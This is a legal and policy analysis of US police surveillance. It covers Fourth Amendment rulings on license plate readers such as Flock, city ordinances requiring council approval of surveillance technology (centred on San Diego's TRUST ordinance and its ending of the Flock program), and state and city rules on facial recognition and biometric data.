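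An officer can limit a phone request to two hours, but can't know before running a plate through a plate-reader system whether it will return three sightings or 300. If the need for a warrant depended on the number of sightings, officers would learn whether they had needed one only after they had looked. Kagan rejected that kind of reasoning too, writing that whether something counts as a search can't depend on what it finds.

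This makes it more natural to ask what the whole system could reveal than what one query returned. But Chatrie doesn't settle how plate readers would fare under that test. Kagan set Knotts aside partly because the beeper was crude and partly because the police there had followed a car only on public roads, whereas a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices. Plate readers are far more sophisticated than a beeper, but they too record only what is on the road, so both sides can cite the opinion.

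### How courts have treated plate readers

Massachusetts's highest court gave the most careful early answer in *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (April 2020). Police investigating heroin sales had used four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod to learn when a suspect crossed. The court held that this was not a search, since the cameras showed little except his trips to and from the Cape. It added that tracking someone with enough cameras in enough places would be a search, but did not say how many cameras that would take.

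Most later rulings have involved few sightings. In *United States v. Martin*, a Virginia judge held that three photographs in 30 days did not reveal the whole of a man's movements, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn't Enough* (2024). A legal blog's post on a federal ruling from northern Ohio, *N.D.Ohio*, quotes the judge's list of earlier cases, including one with two images, one with "five or six" results, and one with about two dozen over ten weeks. The largest had 106 results from 33 places over four and a half months.

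The same list includes a query in Martin that returned 2,500 results, the most Flock would show. Most of these presumably showed other people's cars, since only three photographs were of Martin's. A defendant can object only to a search of his own movements, so the court did not consider the other drivers.

| Case | Location records | Average per day | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatrie (2026) | Phone, about every two minutes | 720 | Yes |
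| Carpenter (2018) | Phone, when it connected to the network | 101 | Yes |
| Schmidt, Norfolk (January 2026) | Car, 526 in about 4.5 months | 4 | No |
| Kyle, Oklahoma (October 2026) | Car, more than 50 in a month | 1.7 | Yes |
| Bowers, Pennsylvania (2021) | Car, 106 in 4.5 months | 0.8 | No |
| Martin, Virginia (2024) | Car, 3 in 30 days | 0.1 | No |

Phones produce far more records than plate readers, but the number of records can't explain all of the rulings. The Norfolk cameras recorded Lee Schmidt's car more than twice as often per day as Flock's network recorded the car in Oklahoma, yet Schmidt lost.

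Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, who weren't suspected of any crime, sued Norfolk in 2024 to stop police from searching records from its 176 cameras without warrants. The federal government filed a statement supporting the city. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for Norfolk in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), holding that the cameras do not capture the whole of a person's movements. The Baltimore ruling, which concerned surveillance planes, is binding in Virginia, but planes that track people across a city leave far fewer gaps than fixed cameras.

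Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit, and their lawyers at the Institute for Justice filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) on April 13. EFF, the ACLU and the Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, supported them. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) argues that Norfolk's program is a search because of what the technology can do. These briefs came more than two months before the Supreme Court threw out the Fourth Circuit's judgment in Chatrie. The Fourth Circuit's judges can no longer reason that a small amount of location data is too little to count as a search, but they could still decide that a camera on a public road is different from a phone.

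Two Cook County residents, Stephanie Scholl and Frank Bednarz, brought a similar challenge against the Illinois State Police, arguing that its plate readers on the expressways around Chicago track everyone who drives there. A federal judge dismissed their case in 2025, and they appealed to the Seventh Circuit. That court's ruling in *United States v. Tuggle* (2021) is a serious obstacle. It held that police did not conduct a search when they recorded the outside of a man's house for about 18 months with cameras on utility poles, though the judges said they were uneasy about where this might lead. Still, the cameras in *Tuggle* watched one house, while a chain of expressway cameras shows where people go.

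State constitutions can protect privacy more strongly than the federal one, but they have rarely helped drivers so far. Flock Safety cites *State v. Simonson*, in which the Washington Court of Appeals was not persuaded by a comparison between Flock photographs and more intrusive tracking. On October 2, 2026, a California judge dismissed a state constitutional challenge to San Jose's cameras. Sullum (2026), in *Despite a Notable Victory in Oklahoma*, calls that outcome much more typical than the previous day's Oklahoma ruling.

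### Oklahoma and Alabama

In May 2026, Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, saw a Mazda SUV with California plates pass his parked car. He followed it and looked it up in Flock, giving "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. As Sullum points out, he had not yet seen a violation or any evidence of a crime. He then stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for changing lanes without signaling.

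While Alaniz questioned Kyle about her trip, he compared her answers with more than 50 sightings of the car in several states over the previous month. He told her that her short stay in California made him suspect drug trafficking. He searched the car and found 91 pounds of methamphetamine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Judge Rules a Deputy's Warrantless Flock Search Was Unconstitutional* (2026), which summarizes reporting by 404 Media.

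On October 1, Judge Sara Hill threw out the Flock records and everything the deputy had found in the car. She accepted that people generally have no expectation of privacy on a public road. But she limited Knotts to the simple technology in that case, and held that a month of sightings across the country intruded on Kyle's privacy in the whole of her movements. She called the network "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance" because it keeps a constantly updated location history for every vehicle its cameras catch.

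Hill's ruling doesn't bind other judges. *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Flock expects a higher court to overturn it. Defendants elsewhere soon made similar arguments. That same month, a man convicted in connection with five armed robberies in North Texas filed an appeal over the Flock cameras that police had used to track him, according to Jones and Freemon (2026), in *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights*.

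In Alabama, a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex cited Hill's ruling and asked Judge Bill Lewis to exclude plate-reader evidence. Lewis refused in the last week of November. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis relied on the rule from Knotts and said Flock provides snapshots rather than round-the-clock surveillance. The judge noted that the system records nothing until a driver passes a camera, and even then keeps only a little information.

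Lewis also objected that Hill had speculated about the future by imagining networks growing until they resembled "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city". He said a court must rule on the facts as they are. This is a fair criticism of the drone passage, though in Carpenter the Supreme Court told judges to take account of more sophisticated systems already in use or development. Hill also didn't need the drone comparison, because Alaniz already had a month of real sightings.

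Lewis is right that these records have gaps. With fewer than two sightings a day, Alaniz could not have known most of what Kyle did that month. But he only wanted to know how long she had been in California, and the records were enough for him to challenge her account at the roadside. The gaps would matter more if police wanted to know which door she had gone through.

The facts in Oklahoma also made Hill's ruling easier to reach. Alaniz had almost no reason to look Kyle up, and Hill wrote that the factors the government used to justify the car search would fit many ordinary people on a long drive. The case would be much harder if a detective had searched one city's cameras after a murder, even though the legal test for what counts as a search doesn't depend on the officer's motives.

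### Always, never or only sometimes?

Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor who has criticized the mosaic theory since 2012, argues that courts can coherently treat either every query of plate records as a search or none of them. He gave a lecture on the subject in October 2026 and posted it on Reason. The argument for treating none as searches is that each camera records only what anyone on the road could see, while the argument for treating all of them as searches is that each query opens a record of where nearly everyone has driven, however little it returns.

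Kerr's argument works well against a rule based on the number of sightings, because officers can't know the number in advance. It also fits Chatrie, in which the Court refused to exempt a few hours of data from Fourth Amendment protection. But courts have worked with imprecise rules before. Carpenter protected seven days of phone records and left open whether shorter periods were protected, a question that stayed unsettled for eight years.

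The Massachusetts approach in McCarthy is a better test of his claim. If the need for a warrant depends on how many cameras a network has and where they are, the answer is the same for every query of that network, and police can learn it before they search. This is coherent in principle, but a judge would have to decide which network to count, since many departments can also search other owners' cameras. A department could come to need a warrant because a neighboring town had turned on data sharing.

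Courts could avoid this by treating every query of a shared network as a search, while still requiring no warrant for small, separate systems such as four cameras on two bridges. For most Flock customers, this rule would be close to Kerr's "always", since few of them search only their own cameras.

*Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) overstates the rulings so far. In the article, published on November 10, Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues that recent federal and state cases indicate that plate readers are unconstitutional. A month earlier, Sullum had found that federal courts almost uniformly reject such claims, and two weeks after Tokson's article, Lewis rejected another one. Hill herself suppressed the results of one deputy's search but did not order any cameras taken down.

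Tokson's view is more persuasive as a prediction. Many of the rulings that favor police came before *Chatrie*, and judges who stressed the small number of sightings in their cases would now need another reason. Some judges were already hesitant. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a robbery case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, Judge J. Philip Calabrese called the question "close and difficult". The northern Ohio ruling that listed earlier cases let prosecutors use the plate records, but warned that evidence police got from such a powerful system without a warrant was at risk. By contrast, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, called the legal issue "pretty cut and dry" in July 2026.

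The public-road rule is still the best argument against Tokson's prediction. Kagan could have abandoned Knotts in Chatrie, but she instead explained why a phone was different. An appeals court that wants to uphold the use of plate readers can rely on that explanation, at least until the Supreme Court takes a case about them.

### What a warrant would change

A warrant rule would have stopped Alaniz, who had nothing to show a judge, but probably not the search for the Brown University gunman's car. Probable cause requires a fair probability that police will find evidence in the place they want to search. After a double murder, a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates might well have been enough. If officers had feared another shooting, they could also have relied on the emergency exception, which Chatrie leaves in place.

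A warrant has to be specific, which is a problem when police search by description rather than for one plate, because a query for gray Nissans also returns innocent people's cars. The geofence warrant in Chatrie had the same problem, because it covered every phone near the credit union. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that warrant invalid because it let police and Google decide whose data to examine more closely. For car searches, a judge could address this by limiting the dates and cameras and requiring officers to come back before tracing any particular vehicle.

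Warrantless use of live hot-list alerts would be the easiest to defend, because the alerts don't reconstruct where a car has been. Hill's ruling concerned a historical search.

Requiring a warrant for every search would produce far more applications than judges could review, so police would have to give up most casual searches, including many for traffic infractions. Bot Mutiny cites 404 Media's count of more than 100,000 warrantless Flock searches a month, and the true number is probably much higher, since the Texas state police log alone recorded several times that many in June 2026.

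Defendants who win the constitutional argument don't always benefit from it. Courts often let prosecutors use evidence that officers obtained in good faith, for example by relying on a judge's warrant or on binding appeals-court precedent. NC Criminal Law predicts that Chatrie will gain nothing from his victory because the police in his case relied on a warrant. Where appeals courts have already approved warrantless plate searches, a new rule might help only later defendants.

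### Video from private owners

Police usually don't need a warrant when a homeowner gives them a doorbell clip. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, and since 1921 the Supreme Court has allowed police to use what private people bring them. The owner made the recording and can share it, just as a neighbor can describe what they saw from the window. A passerby who was recorded has no constitutional right to stop the owner from sharing it. In Chatrie, by contrast, police used a legal order to make Google hand over a user's records. Police also need legal authority to force a homeowner to give up video, and Ring asks for a search warrant before it hands over footage.

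A doorbell camera also records only one place. Even a month of clips would show when someone passed that house but not where they went next, so the footage is much closer to a witness's memory than to the phone location records in *Carpenter*.

Someone who puts up or aims a camera because an officer asked them to may count as a government agent, in which case the Fourth Amendment applies. Asking a neighborhood for existing clips, as police do through Ring's Community Requests, probably doesn't make residents government agents.

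Ongoing police access to private cameras is harder to classify. A homeowners' association may willingly share its plate-reader records, but the drivers recorded never agreed to that, and police can search those records together with those of hundreds of other owners. Commercial databases built from repossession companies' scans raise the same issue. In *United States v. Yang* (2020), postal inspectors had searched one of those databases, but the Ninth Circuit ruled for the government on the narrower ground that the driver had kept a rental car past its due date.

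## What must cities disclose and approve before police use cameras?

A city can decide whether police may have cameras at all, even where they don't need a warrant to search the records. But Michael Soyfer, one of the lawyers suing Norfolk, says in Falayi (2026), *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests*, that police in many places sign the contract without a council vote, after little more than reading the vendor's marketing and talking to another department.

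A surveillance ordinance is a local law that requires a department to tell the public what surveillance technology it wants to buy and how it will use it, then get approval from elected officials. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first full version in June 2016. That September, the ACLU began a national campaign for similar laws, with a model bill. More than 20 cities and counties have since adopted such a law.

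### The steps in San Diego

San Diego passed its Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in August 2022. The steps below come from the amended text, City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024).

City staff first list the devices and software that collect or analyze information about identifiable people. For each item, the department writes two documents. The *use policy* sets binding rules on what the technology is for, who may see the data, how long the city keeps it, which outsiders can get it and how someone will check for misuse. The *impact report* explains how the technology works, what it costs and whom it might harm. It must also cover the alternatives and other cities' experience, including scandals and court rulings.

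In San Diego, the department must hold at least one public meeting in every council district where it will use the technology. In practice, police typically hold one central meeting and broadcast it to other sites, where an officer takes questions, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). A volunteer Privacy Advisory Board then has 90 days to recommend approval, propose changes or object. The council can ignore the board's advice, and if the board doesn't act within 90 days, staff can go to the council without a recommendation.

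The council may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the policy will protect civil liberties, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less. Police need a new vote to use the technology for a purpose or in a place the policy doesn't mention. In an emergency, they can use it without meeting these requirements, but they must report the use immediately and stop when the emergency ends.

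Each February the department reports on the past year, including data sharing, complaints, audits, violations and costs. The board advises again, and the council decides whether to keep, change or withdraw the policy. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) recommends that the person who audits a system usually not be a supervisor. A supervisor may be the one accused, as the police chief was in the Braselton case.

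Someone affected by a serious breach can sue the city for at least $1,000 in damages, or $100 for each day the breach lasts if that is more. But the city first gets 30 days to fix the problem, and doing so gives it a defense. A winning plaintiff can recover no more than $15,000 in attorney's fees, and few lawyers would take on a complicated case for that sum. Drivers also can't sue over a search if they don't know it happened.

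### How other cities differ

San Diego largely modeled its ordinance on Oakland's. Other cities' versions differ mainly in who reviews a proposal and what residents can do about a violation.

| City | Who reviews before the vote | Examples of what is exempt | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland (2018) | An appointed privacy commission | Police interview-room recorders, dispatch systems | Lawsuit, with minimum damages |
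| Seattle (2017) | City staff and a community working group | Body cameras, red-light cameras | Lawsuit for a court order, after notice |
| San Francisco (2019) | A city technology committee | Some work by the sheriff and district attorney | Lawsuit for a court order, after notice |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts (2018) | The city manager | Security cameras on city property | Lawsuit for a court order, after notice |

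Santa Clara County is stricter with plaintiffs. It caps attorney's fees at $7,500 and pays them only if its employees acted arbitrarily or capriciously, according to a 2020 city attorney's analysis attached to the San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst's *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022).

A lawsuit can fail even when police did not get the required approval. In 2020, San Francisco police watched protests through a business district's cameras without the approval of the Board of Supervisors, and three activists sued. A judge ruled for the city in 2022 because police had already used the same cameras for 24 hours around the 2019 Pride parade, before the ordinance requiring approval took effect. The same ordinance banned city departments from using facial recognition. In March 2024, voters loosened the approval rules by letting police try most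 new technologies for a year before submitting a policy.

There is little academic research on these laws, and most of it examines the process rather than effects on policing. Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability*, studied Seattle's ordinance and compared it with laws in five other cities. They found notable cases in which city employees did not recognize that a technology they were describing relied on algorithms or machine learning. A council that reads such a description could approve a camera without learning that its power comes from its software.

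### New York's law without a vote

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, passed in 2020, requires police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology and take public comments. The City Council doesn't vote on the technology, so police can proceed despite public objections. Instead, the police department's inspector general audits compliance every year.

In November 2022, the inspector general found that police had repeated much the same general language in many of their policies and grouped different technologies together, which made it hard to check how police used any one technology. The council amended the act in 2025 to require more specific disclosures, including which outside agencies receive data. The changes make audits easier but still don't give the council power to refuse a camera system.

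### San Diego's plate readers

San Diego wrote its ordinance because of cameras in its streetlights. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors to study traffic and parking. Police took more than a year to realize that 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, and in 2018 they began using the footage in investigations, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant-rights group that campaigned against the cameras. After a public outcry, the mayor ordered the cameras off in September 2020 until the city had an ordinance.

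The city gave its departments one year to get approval for technology they already used. But by mid-2023, Cities Today reported, staff had counted more than 300 items and none had completed the process. The council extended the deadline by three years, to September 2026.

That year, the council voted 6–3 to approve a new system of license plate readers, according to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025). The Privacy Advisory Board had recommended rejecting the policy, EFF says. The 500 units combined streetlight cameras with Flock's plate-reading software. EFF also cites reports that police used them at Comic-Con and Pride without the approval the ordinance required.

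In January 2024 the San Diego City Council voted 6–2 to exempt police databases, fixed security cameras on city property and many office tools from the city's surveillance transparency law (KPBS, *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law*, 2024). The amended ordinance also exempts city employees assigned to federal task forces, but only for that work.

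A late amendment exempted software that police use to analyze data from technology the council has already approved. This exemption could matter more than the others, because vendors now add AI features to cameras already in place. Police might argue that a plain-language search for people in street video needs no new impact report. Opponents could point to the clause requiring a vote before police use a technology in a way the policy doesn't describe. It is unclear which clause would apply.

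The San Diego Police Department's first annual report on the plate readers left out a period just after launch when other California agencies could search the city's data. The department acknowledged the omission in a June 2025 memo and corrected it in its *Revised Annual Report* (2025). The police chief, Scott Wahl, called the other agencies' access an honest mistake and told the council that the auditing system had caught it.

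San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board wasn't satisfied with the revised report. In its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), the board concluded that neither Flock nor the police were complying with the ordinance, and it advised the council to stop using the readers until the problems were fixed. It wanted a written statement from Flock that no outsiders had seen the data beyond those already reported, because the city had no practical way to check. The audit logs probably covered only the police department's portion of Flock's system, not the wider Amazon servers that hosted the system.

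Flock had also supplied an outside auditor's security report, but it didn't cover privacy. Apparently nobody at the city was reviewing such reports. The board also found that police had credited the readers with helping in 11 homicide cases without saying how many homicides there had been.

A week later, a council committee voted unanimously to disregard the board's recommendation, ABC 10 News reported. On December 9, 2025, the full council approved the continued use of 54 police technologies, including the plate readers, which it kept 5–3 with one abstention. Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025) reports that police said they had already expanded audits and tightened data sharing in response to the board. The June 2026 budget also left the plate readers in place.

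Then several members changed their minds. Councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the readers, withdrew his support on October 13, 2026. He still believed police used them responsibly but said people feared they were helping the federal immigration crackdown, according to KOGO News' *City Council Votes To End Flock Camera Contract* (2026). The vote in that headline was actually taken by the budget committee, on October 21, and still needed the full council's approval.

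On November 12, McWhinney (2026) revealed in *San Diego Police used Flock to surveil officers, domestic violence victim* that police had tracked an officer and a domestic violence victim while investigating a suspected sexual relationship between them. The ordinance exempts technology the city uses for internal investigations of its employees, which might cover the officer. The exemption doesn't mention members of the public, such as the victim.

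The full council voted 7–0, with two members absent, on November 16 to end the program. It acted through the ordinance's annual review, which the council president had moved up from December. Mayor Todd Gloria had said in October that limiting the readers would make life easier for criminals, but he promised not to veto the decision, according to a KPBS article in PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). The council also ended the streetlight camera program.

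By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were closing the system down. Police can keep records they had already saved as evidence, and the city is working with Flock to delete the rest. The city plans to take down the cameras by February 1, according to *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Ludy, 2026).

The ordinance helped by guaranteeing the council a vote every year and by putting the board's objections on record. But the council had kept the cameras after the same review 11 months earlier, when it already had most of those objections. The later decision was probably driven more by fear of immigration enforcement and by reporters who uncovered the internal investigation. Cities without such ordinances have canceled Flock contracts too.

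### What a police chief may not know

In March 2026 a resident of Williamsburg, Virginia, asked the police department at the College of William & Mary how it shared data from its Flock cameras. The chief, Don Butler, passed the question to Flock, writing that he was "trying to be transparent" and wanted to be sure he answered correctly.

Several days later, Flock vice president Chris Colwell sent him a list of questions with scripted answers that he could forward unchanged or paste into a memo. One question was whether anyone had breached Flock's systems, and the scripted answer was no. Falayi, who obtained the emails through records requests, found that the reply did not directly address how the college's data were shared. A college spokesman said the exchange was standard and that the college sometimes relies on Flock's experts for technical questions.

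Who can search a department's cameras depends on the department's own settings, which its chief should be able to look up, although it is reasonable to ask a vendor how its product works. A use policy like San Diego's would have required the chief to answer the resident's question before the cameras were installed.

Butler's uncertainty isn't unusual. Police in Syracuse, New York, accidentally shared their plate records through Flock's national network, and outsiders searched them 4.4 million times in one year, according to the ACLU's *How to Fight Deployment of Flock* (2026). San Diego's omission of a period of outside access shows that a written policy can't prevent every such mistake, though the city did at least have to explain it in public.

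Flock also coaches police departments for public meetings. Falayi describes a company guide that advises police to talk about local needs and crime rather than try to convince opponents that the cameras aren't mass surveillance. Flock declined to comment. Preparing for a hearing isn't improper, but a council that hears only the vendor's arguments from its own police has no independent assessment to weigh against them.

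### Transparency portals

Some departments publish information that no law requires them to disclose. Flock offers its customers a public web page, called a transparency portal, that can show the number of cameras, the retention period, the agencies with access, and recent totals of vehicles and searches. Oakland's page, for example, supplied the scan and alert counts that made its hit rate look high. San Diego police went further by posting weekly audits of their system online, according to OB Rag's *Council Committee Approves Reauthorization of License Plate Readers for San Diego Police* (2025).

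A portal costs little, and residents can read it without filing a records request. But the department generally chooses what to publish and can stop at any time. The agencies listed as having permission to search may also differ from those that did search, as happened with the Texas state police. Residents also can't tell from the total number of searches whether any of them was justified.

### Objections about delay, secrecy and cost

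Officials mainly object that ordinances cover too much and cause delays. San Diego originally defined surveillance technology so broadly that the city's list included Google Maps and email newsletter software. Without the 2023 extension, the city might have had to pause tools that staff used every day.

The complaint about Google Maps is fair, and exempting ordinary office software was sensible. San Diego's council went much further when it exempted police databases and analysis software. In 2022, the city's budget analyst had suggested a narrower fix, excusing tools from annual reports if the board or council found that they didn't affect civil liberties. The delays mostly postponed oversight and did little to hold up policing, because departments could keep using existing technology while it waited for review.

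Police also argue that disclosure helps criminals avoid detection, as New York's police department did in opposing the POST Act. To address this concern, San Diego's ordinance lets departments withhold sensitive details and exact camera locations, and allows closed briefings on cybersecurity threats. Most roadside cameras are in plain view anyway, and volunteers map them.

Critics in San Diego complain that police still disclose too little. The TRUST SD Coalition, which wrote the ordinance's first draft, notes in its *2026 Community Review Regarding the SDPD 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2026) that police used Callyo, a phone tool for investigators, 40,210 times in 2025. The coalition objects that police described the tool's features poorly in their annual report and didn't specify which outside police forces received its data.

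In 2022 the budget analyst estimated that the police and the city attorney's office might each need one or two more employees for this work, at $100,000 to $150,000 each, besides a $162,000 compliance manager the city had already budgeted for. Four new employees would cost at most $600,000 a year and would cover every technology the two offices use. EFF estimates that the camera program alone cost more than $3.5 million in one year. Yet in November 2025 the board reported that San Diego still had no professional privacy staff, so employees without specialized training were writing the reports and volunteers were checking them.

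## Where is facial recognition banned or restricted?

Some cities ban their own agencies from using facial recognition at all, rather than requiring them to get approval. No federal law specifically governs police use, so the rules depend on the place and on who runs the software. City bans usually don't apply to shops or homeowners. Illinois has the strictest law on companies, but it doesn't apply to the police.

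### City agencies

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban government use of facial recognition (Rutgers Policy Lab, 2026). Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use* reports that the rules covered all 53 city departments but exempted the airport and the port. Businesses and individuals could still use the software, and police could still use footage from private cameras.

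The city amended the ban that December, partly because ordinary phones come with facial recognition built in. Departments may own such a product if they can't delete the function and don't use it. They may also receive a face match they didn't ask for if they log it in an annual report. A 2024 ballot measure let police try new technology for a year but left the ban in place.

Oakland's council voted unanimously in July 2019 to ban government use of facial recognition, making it the third city to do so, according to The Verge's *Oakland city council votes to ban government use of facial recognition*. Boston followed in June 2020 and Minneapolis in February 2021. Boston's ordinance lets police use a match that someone else produced, provided the city didn't request it.

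A ban is hard to write without this kind of exception, because police often can't tell how an outsider identified someone. An ACLU of Massachusetts official made this point in Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*, adding that police might ignore a rule against using any outside information.

Cities then stopped passing bans for a while. Roughly 18 cities had one by the end of 2020 and five more passed one in 2021, but none did in 2022 or the first half of 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Some places reversed course, which Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributes to rising crime and more lobbying by the technology's developers. California let a three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expire at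 the start of 2023.

The most recent decisions include both a ban and a planned deployment. Milwaukee's police department banned its own use of facial recognition "for now" in February 2026, after more than 60 residents came to a contentious hearing (Holmes, *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*, 2026). A department can usually lift its own ban more easily than a council can repeal an ordinance. In June, Kansas City, Missouri, was preparing to put cameras on some public buses that would check passengers against lists of banned riders and missing people (Associated Press, *A city's push for facial recognition on public buses ignites debate*, 2026).

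### Private businesses

In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, banned facial recognition by city agencies. It went further than other cities by also banning its use, from January 2021, by private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops, restaurants and hotels. The ban exempts unlocking a phone, face detection in social media apps and anything another law requires. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 for each day it lasted, whichever is more.

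New York City requires most businesses that collect customers' biometric identifiers to put up a sign, and forbids them to sell the data. Customers who see the sign can shop elsewhere, but it helps less if the store is the only supermarket within walking distance. The New York group S.T.O.P. was still calling for a ban in 2026.

### Companies that collect face data

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) regulates private companies and individuals that collect fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of face geometry, whether or not they do so in a place open to the public. Before collecting this data, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a deletion schedule and may not sell the data. The Act doesn't cover an ordinary photograph, but it may cover a template that software extracts from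 one.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue violators themselves. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that they can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. This matters because people whose faces a company has scanned rarely lose money or even find out.

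In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court held that every scan is a separate violation. Suppose a company's doorbells scanned one delivery driver eight times a shift for 250 shifts, without consent. At $1,000 a scan, the driver's claim would be

8 × 250 × $1,000 = $2,000,000

The court said judges could award less, but the potential sums alarmed employers. In August 2024 Illinois amended the act so that a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier in the same way. The driver's claim would fall to $1,000, though a class action for many thousands of people could still be expensive. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as a written release.

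The Illinois act doesn't cover government agencies or contractors working for them, but it has affected police indirectly. In 2022 Clearview AI, which built a face-search database from pictures on the internet, settled an ACLU lawsuit under the act. Clearview agreed to stop selling database access to most private businesses nationwide and, for five years, to police in Illinois.

Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but neither lets people sue as easily.

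| Law | What a company must do first | Who can sue under it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (2008) | Give written notice and get a written release | The person whose data it collected | $1,000 or $5,000 |
| Texas (2009) | Give notice and get consent, which need not be written | The attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Washington (2017) | Give notice, get consent or offer a way to prevent later commercial use | The attorney general | Consumer-protection penalties |

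The Texas law shows that a state can enforce such rules without private lawsuits if its attorney general chooses to. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face tagging on Facebook. But if the attorney general doesn't pursue a visitor's complaint, the visitor has no remedy under that law.

Washington's 2017 law is much weaker for cameras. It excludes data generated from photographs and video, which seems to leave out most face templates, and it exempts security purposes. A 2023 Washington law on health data may offer more protection, because it counts biometric data as health data and allows private lawsuits.

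Consent laws are particularly hard to comply with when using doorbell cameras. An owner could ask a friend to sign a release before adding them to Ring's Familiar Faces feature, but neither Ring nor the owner can get consent from a stranger before the software checks their face. Ring has avoided the problem by not offering the feature in Illinois, Texas and Portland.

Ring may have been more cautious in Portland than the law required. The city's ban doesn't cover private residences, so it probably wouldn't apply to most doorbells. But shops can use Ring cameras too, and Ring may have found it simpler to switch off facial recognition across the city. Portland residents still lose that protection when they visit Seattle.

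### State rules for police

Several states let police use facial recognition under conditions.

| State | Main condition for a search | Another limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maine (2021) | Probable cause that the unknown person committed a serious crime | A match alone can't justify an arrest or search |
| Virginia (2022) | One of a list of approved purposes | Police can't cite a match to establish probable cause for a warrant |
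| Montana (2023) | Generally a warrant, in a serious case | No continuous facial surveillance |
| Maryland (2024) | One of a list of mostly serious crimes, or a public threat | A match can't be the only basis for an arrest, and prosecutors must disclose it |

Police officers in Maine can't run facial recognition searches themselves. They have to ask the state motor vehicle bureau or the FBI to do it. Maine also allows searches to identify missing or dead people.

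Montana's warrant requirement should stop officers from looking up a protester out of curiosity, but it would do less to prevent a false match. If a video clearly shows someone robbing a store, police can easily show probable cause that the unknown person committed a crime, and the judge approves the search before anyone knows whose name it will return. Rules about what police must do after a match, such as Maryland's, are more likely to protect an innocent person whom the software misidentifies.

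Virginia's rule keeps facial recognition matches out of warrant applications, which forces police to find other evidence. But the judge may not learn that the investigation began with a match. Knowing this could affect the judge's decision, as it probably would have in the Kentucky case of Alain Vizcay Osorio.

Virginia also requires facial recognition software to have found the right person at least 98% of the time in a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. But that score measures only missed matches, so false matches need a separate limit.

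Disclosing a facial recognition search gives defendants a chance to challenge the match. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a robbery defendant was entitled to details of the software and the search that had identified him. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) reports that police in many places don't mention such searches.

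The Post, citing the Security Industry Association, counted four states that explicitly barred their police from live facial recognition as of May 2025: Maryland, Montana, Vermont and Virginia. At least 19 cities in nine other states did the same.

### The Detroit settlement

Detroit's rules come from a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a face match. In the June 2024 settlement, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest anyone based only on a match, or only on a match followed by a photo lineup. Officers must have independent evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they hold such a lineup, which makes the lineup less likely to repeat the software's mistake.

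Detroit must also train officers on facial recognition's higher error rates for people of color, and audit cases since 2017 in which police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. Unlike the ordinary department policy already in force when police arrested Osorio, the agreement is enforceable in federal court for four years, until mid-2028.

### New Orleans

New Orleans banned facial recognition, then allowed it under strict conditions, and later learned that its police officers had been receiving live alerts that violated those conditions.

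The New Orleans City Council voted 6–1 to ban facial recognition in December 2020, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. A month earlier, The Lens had revealed that police were getting face searches from state and federal agencies after years of denying that they used the technology. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said he hadn't known about the searches. The ban covered both the software and information from face searches, but police could use evidence produced without the city's request or knowledge. An earlier draft also included an approval process for all surveillance technology, which the council dropped.

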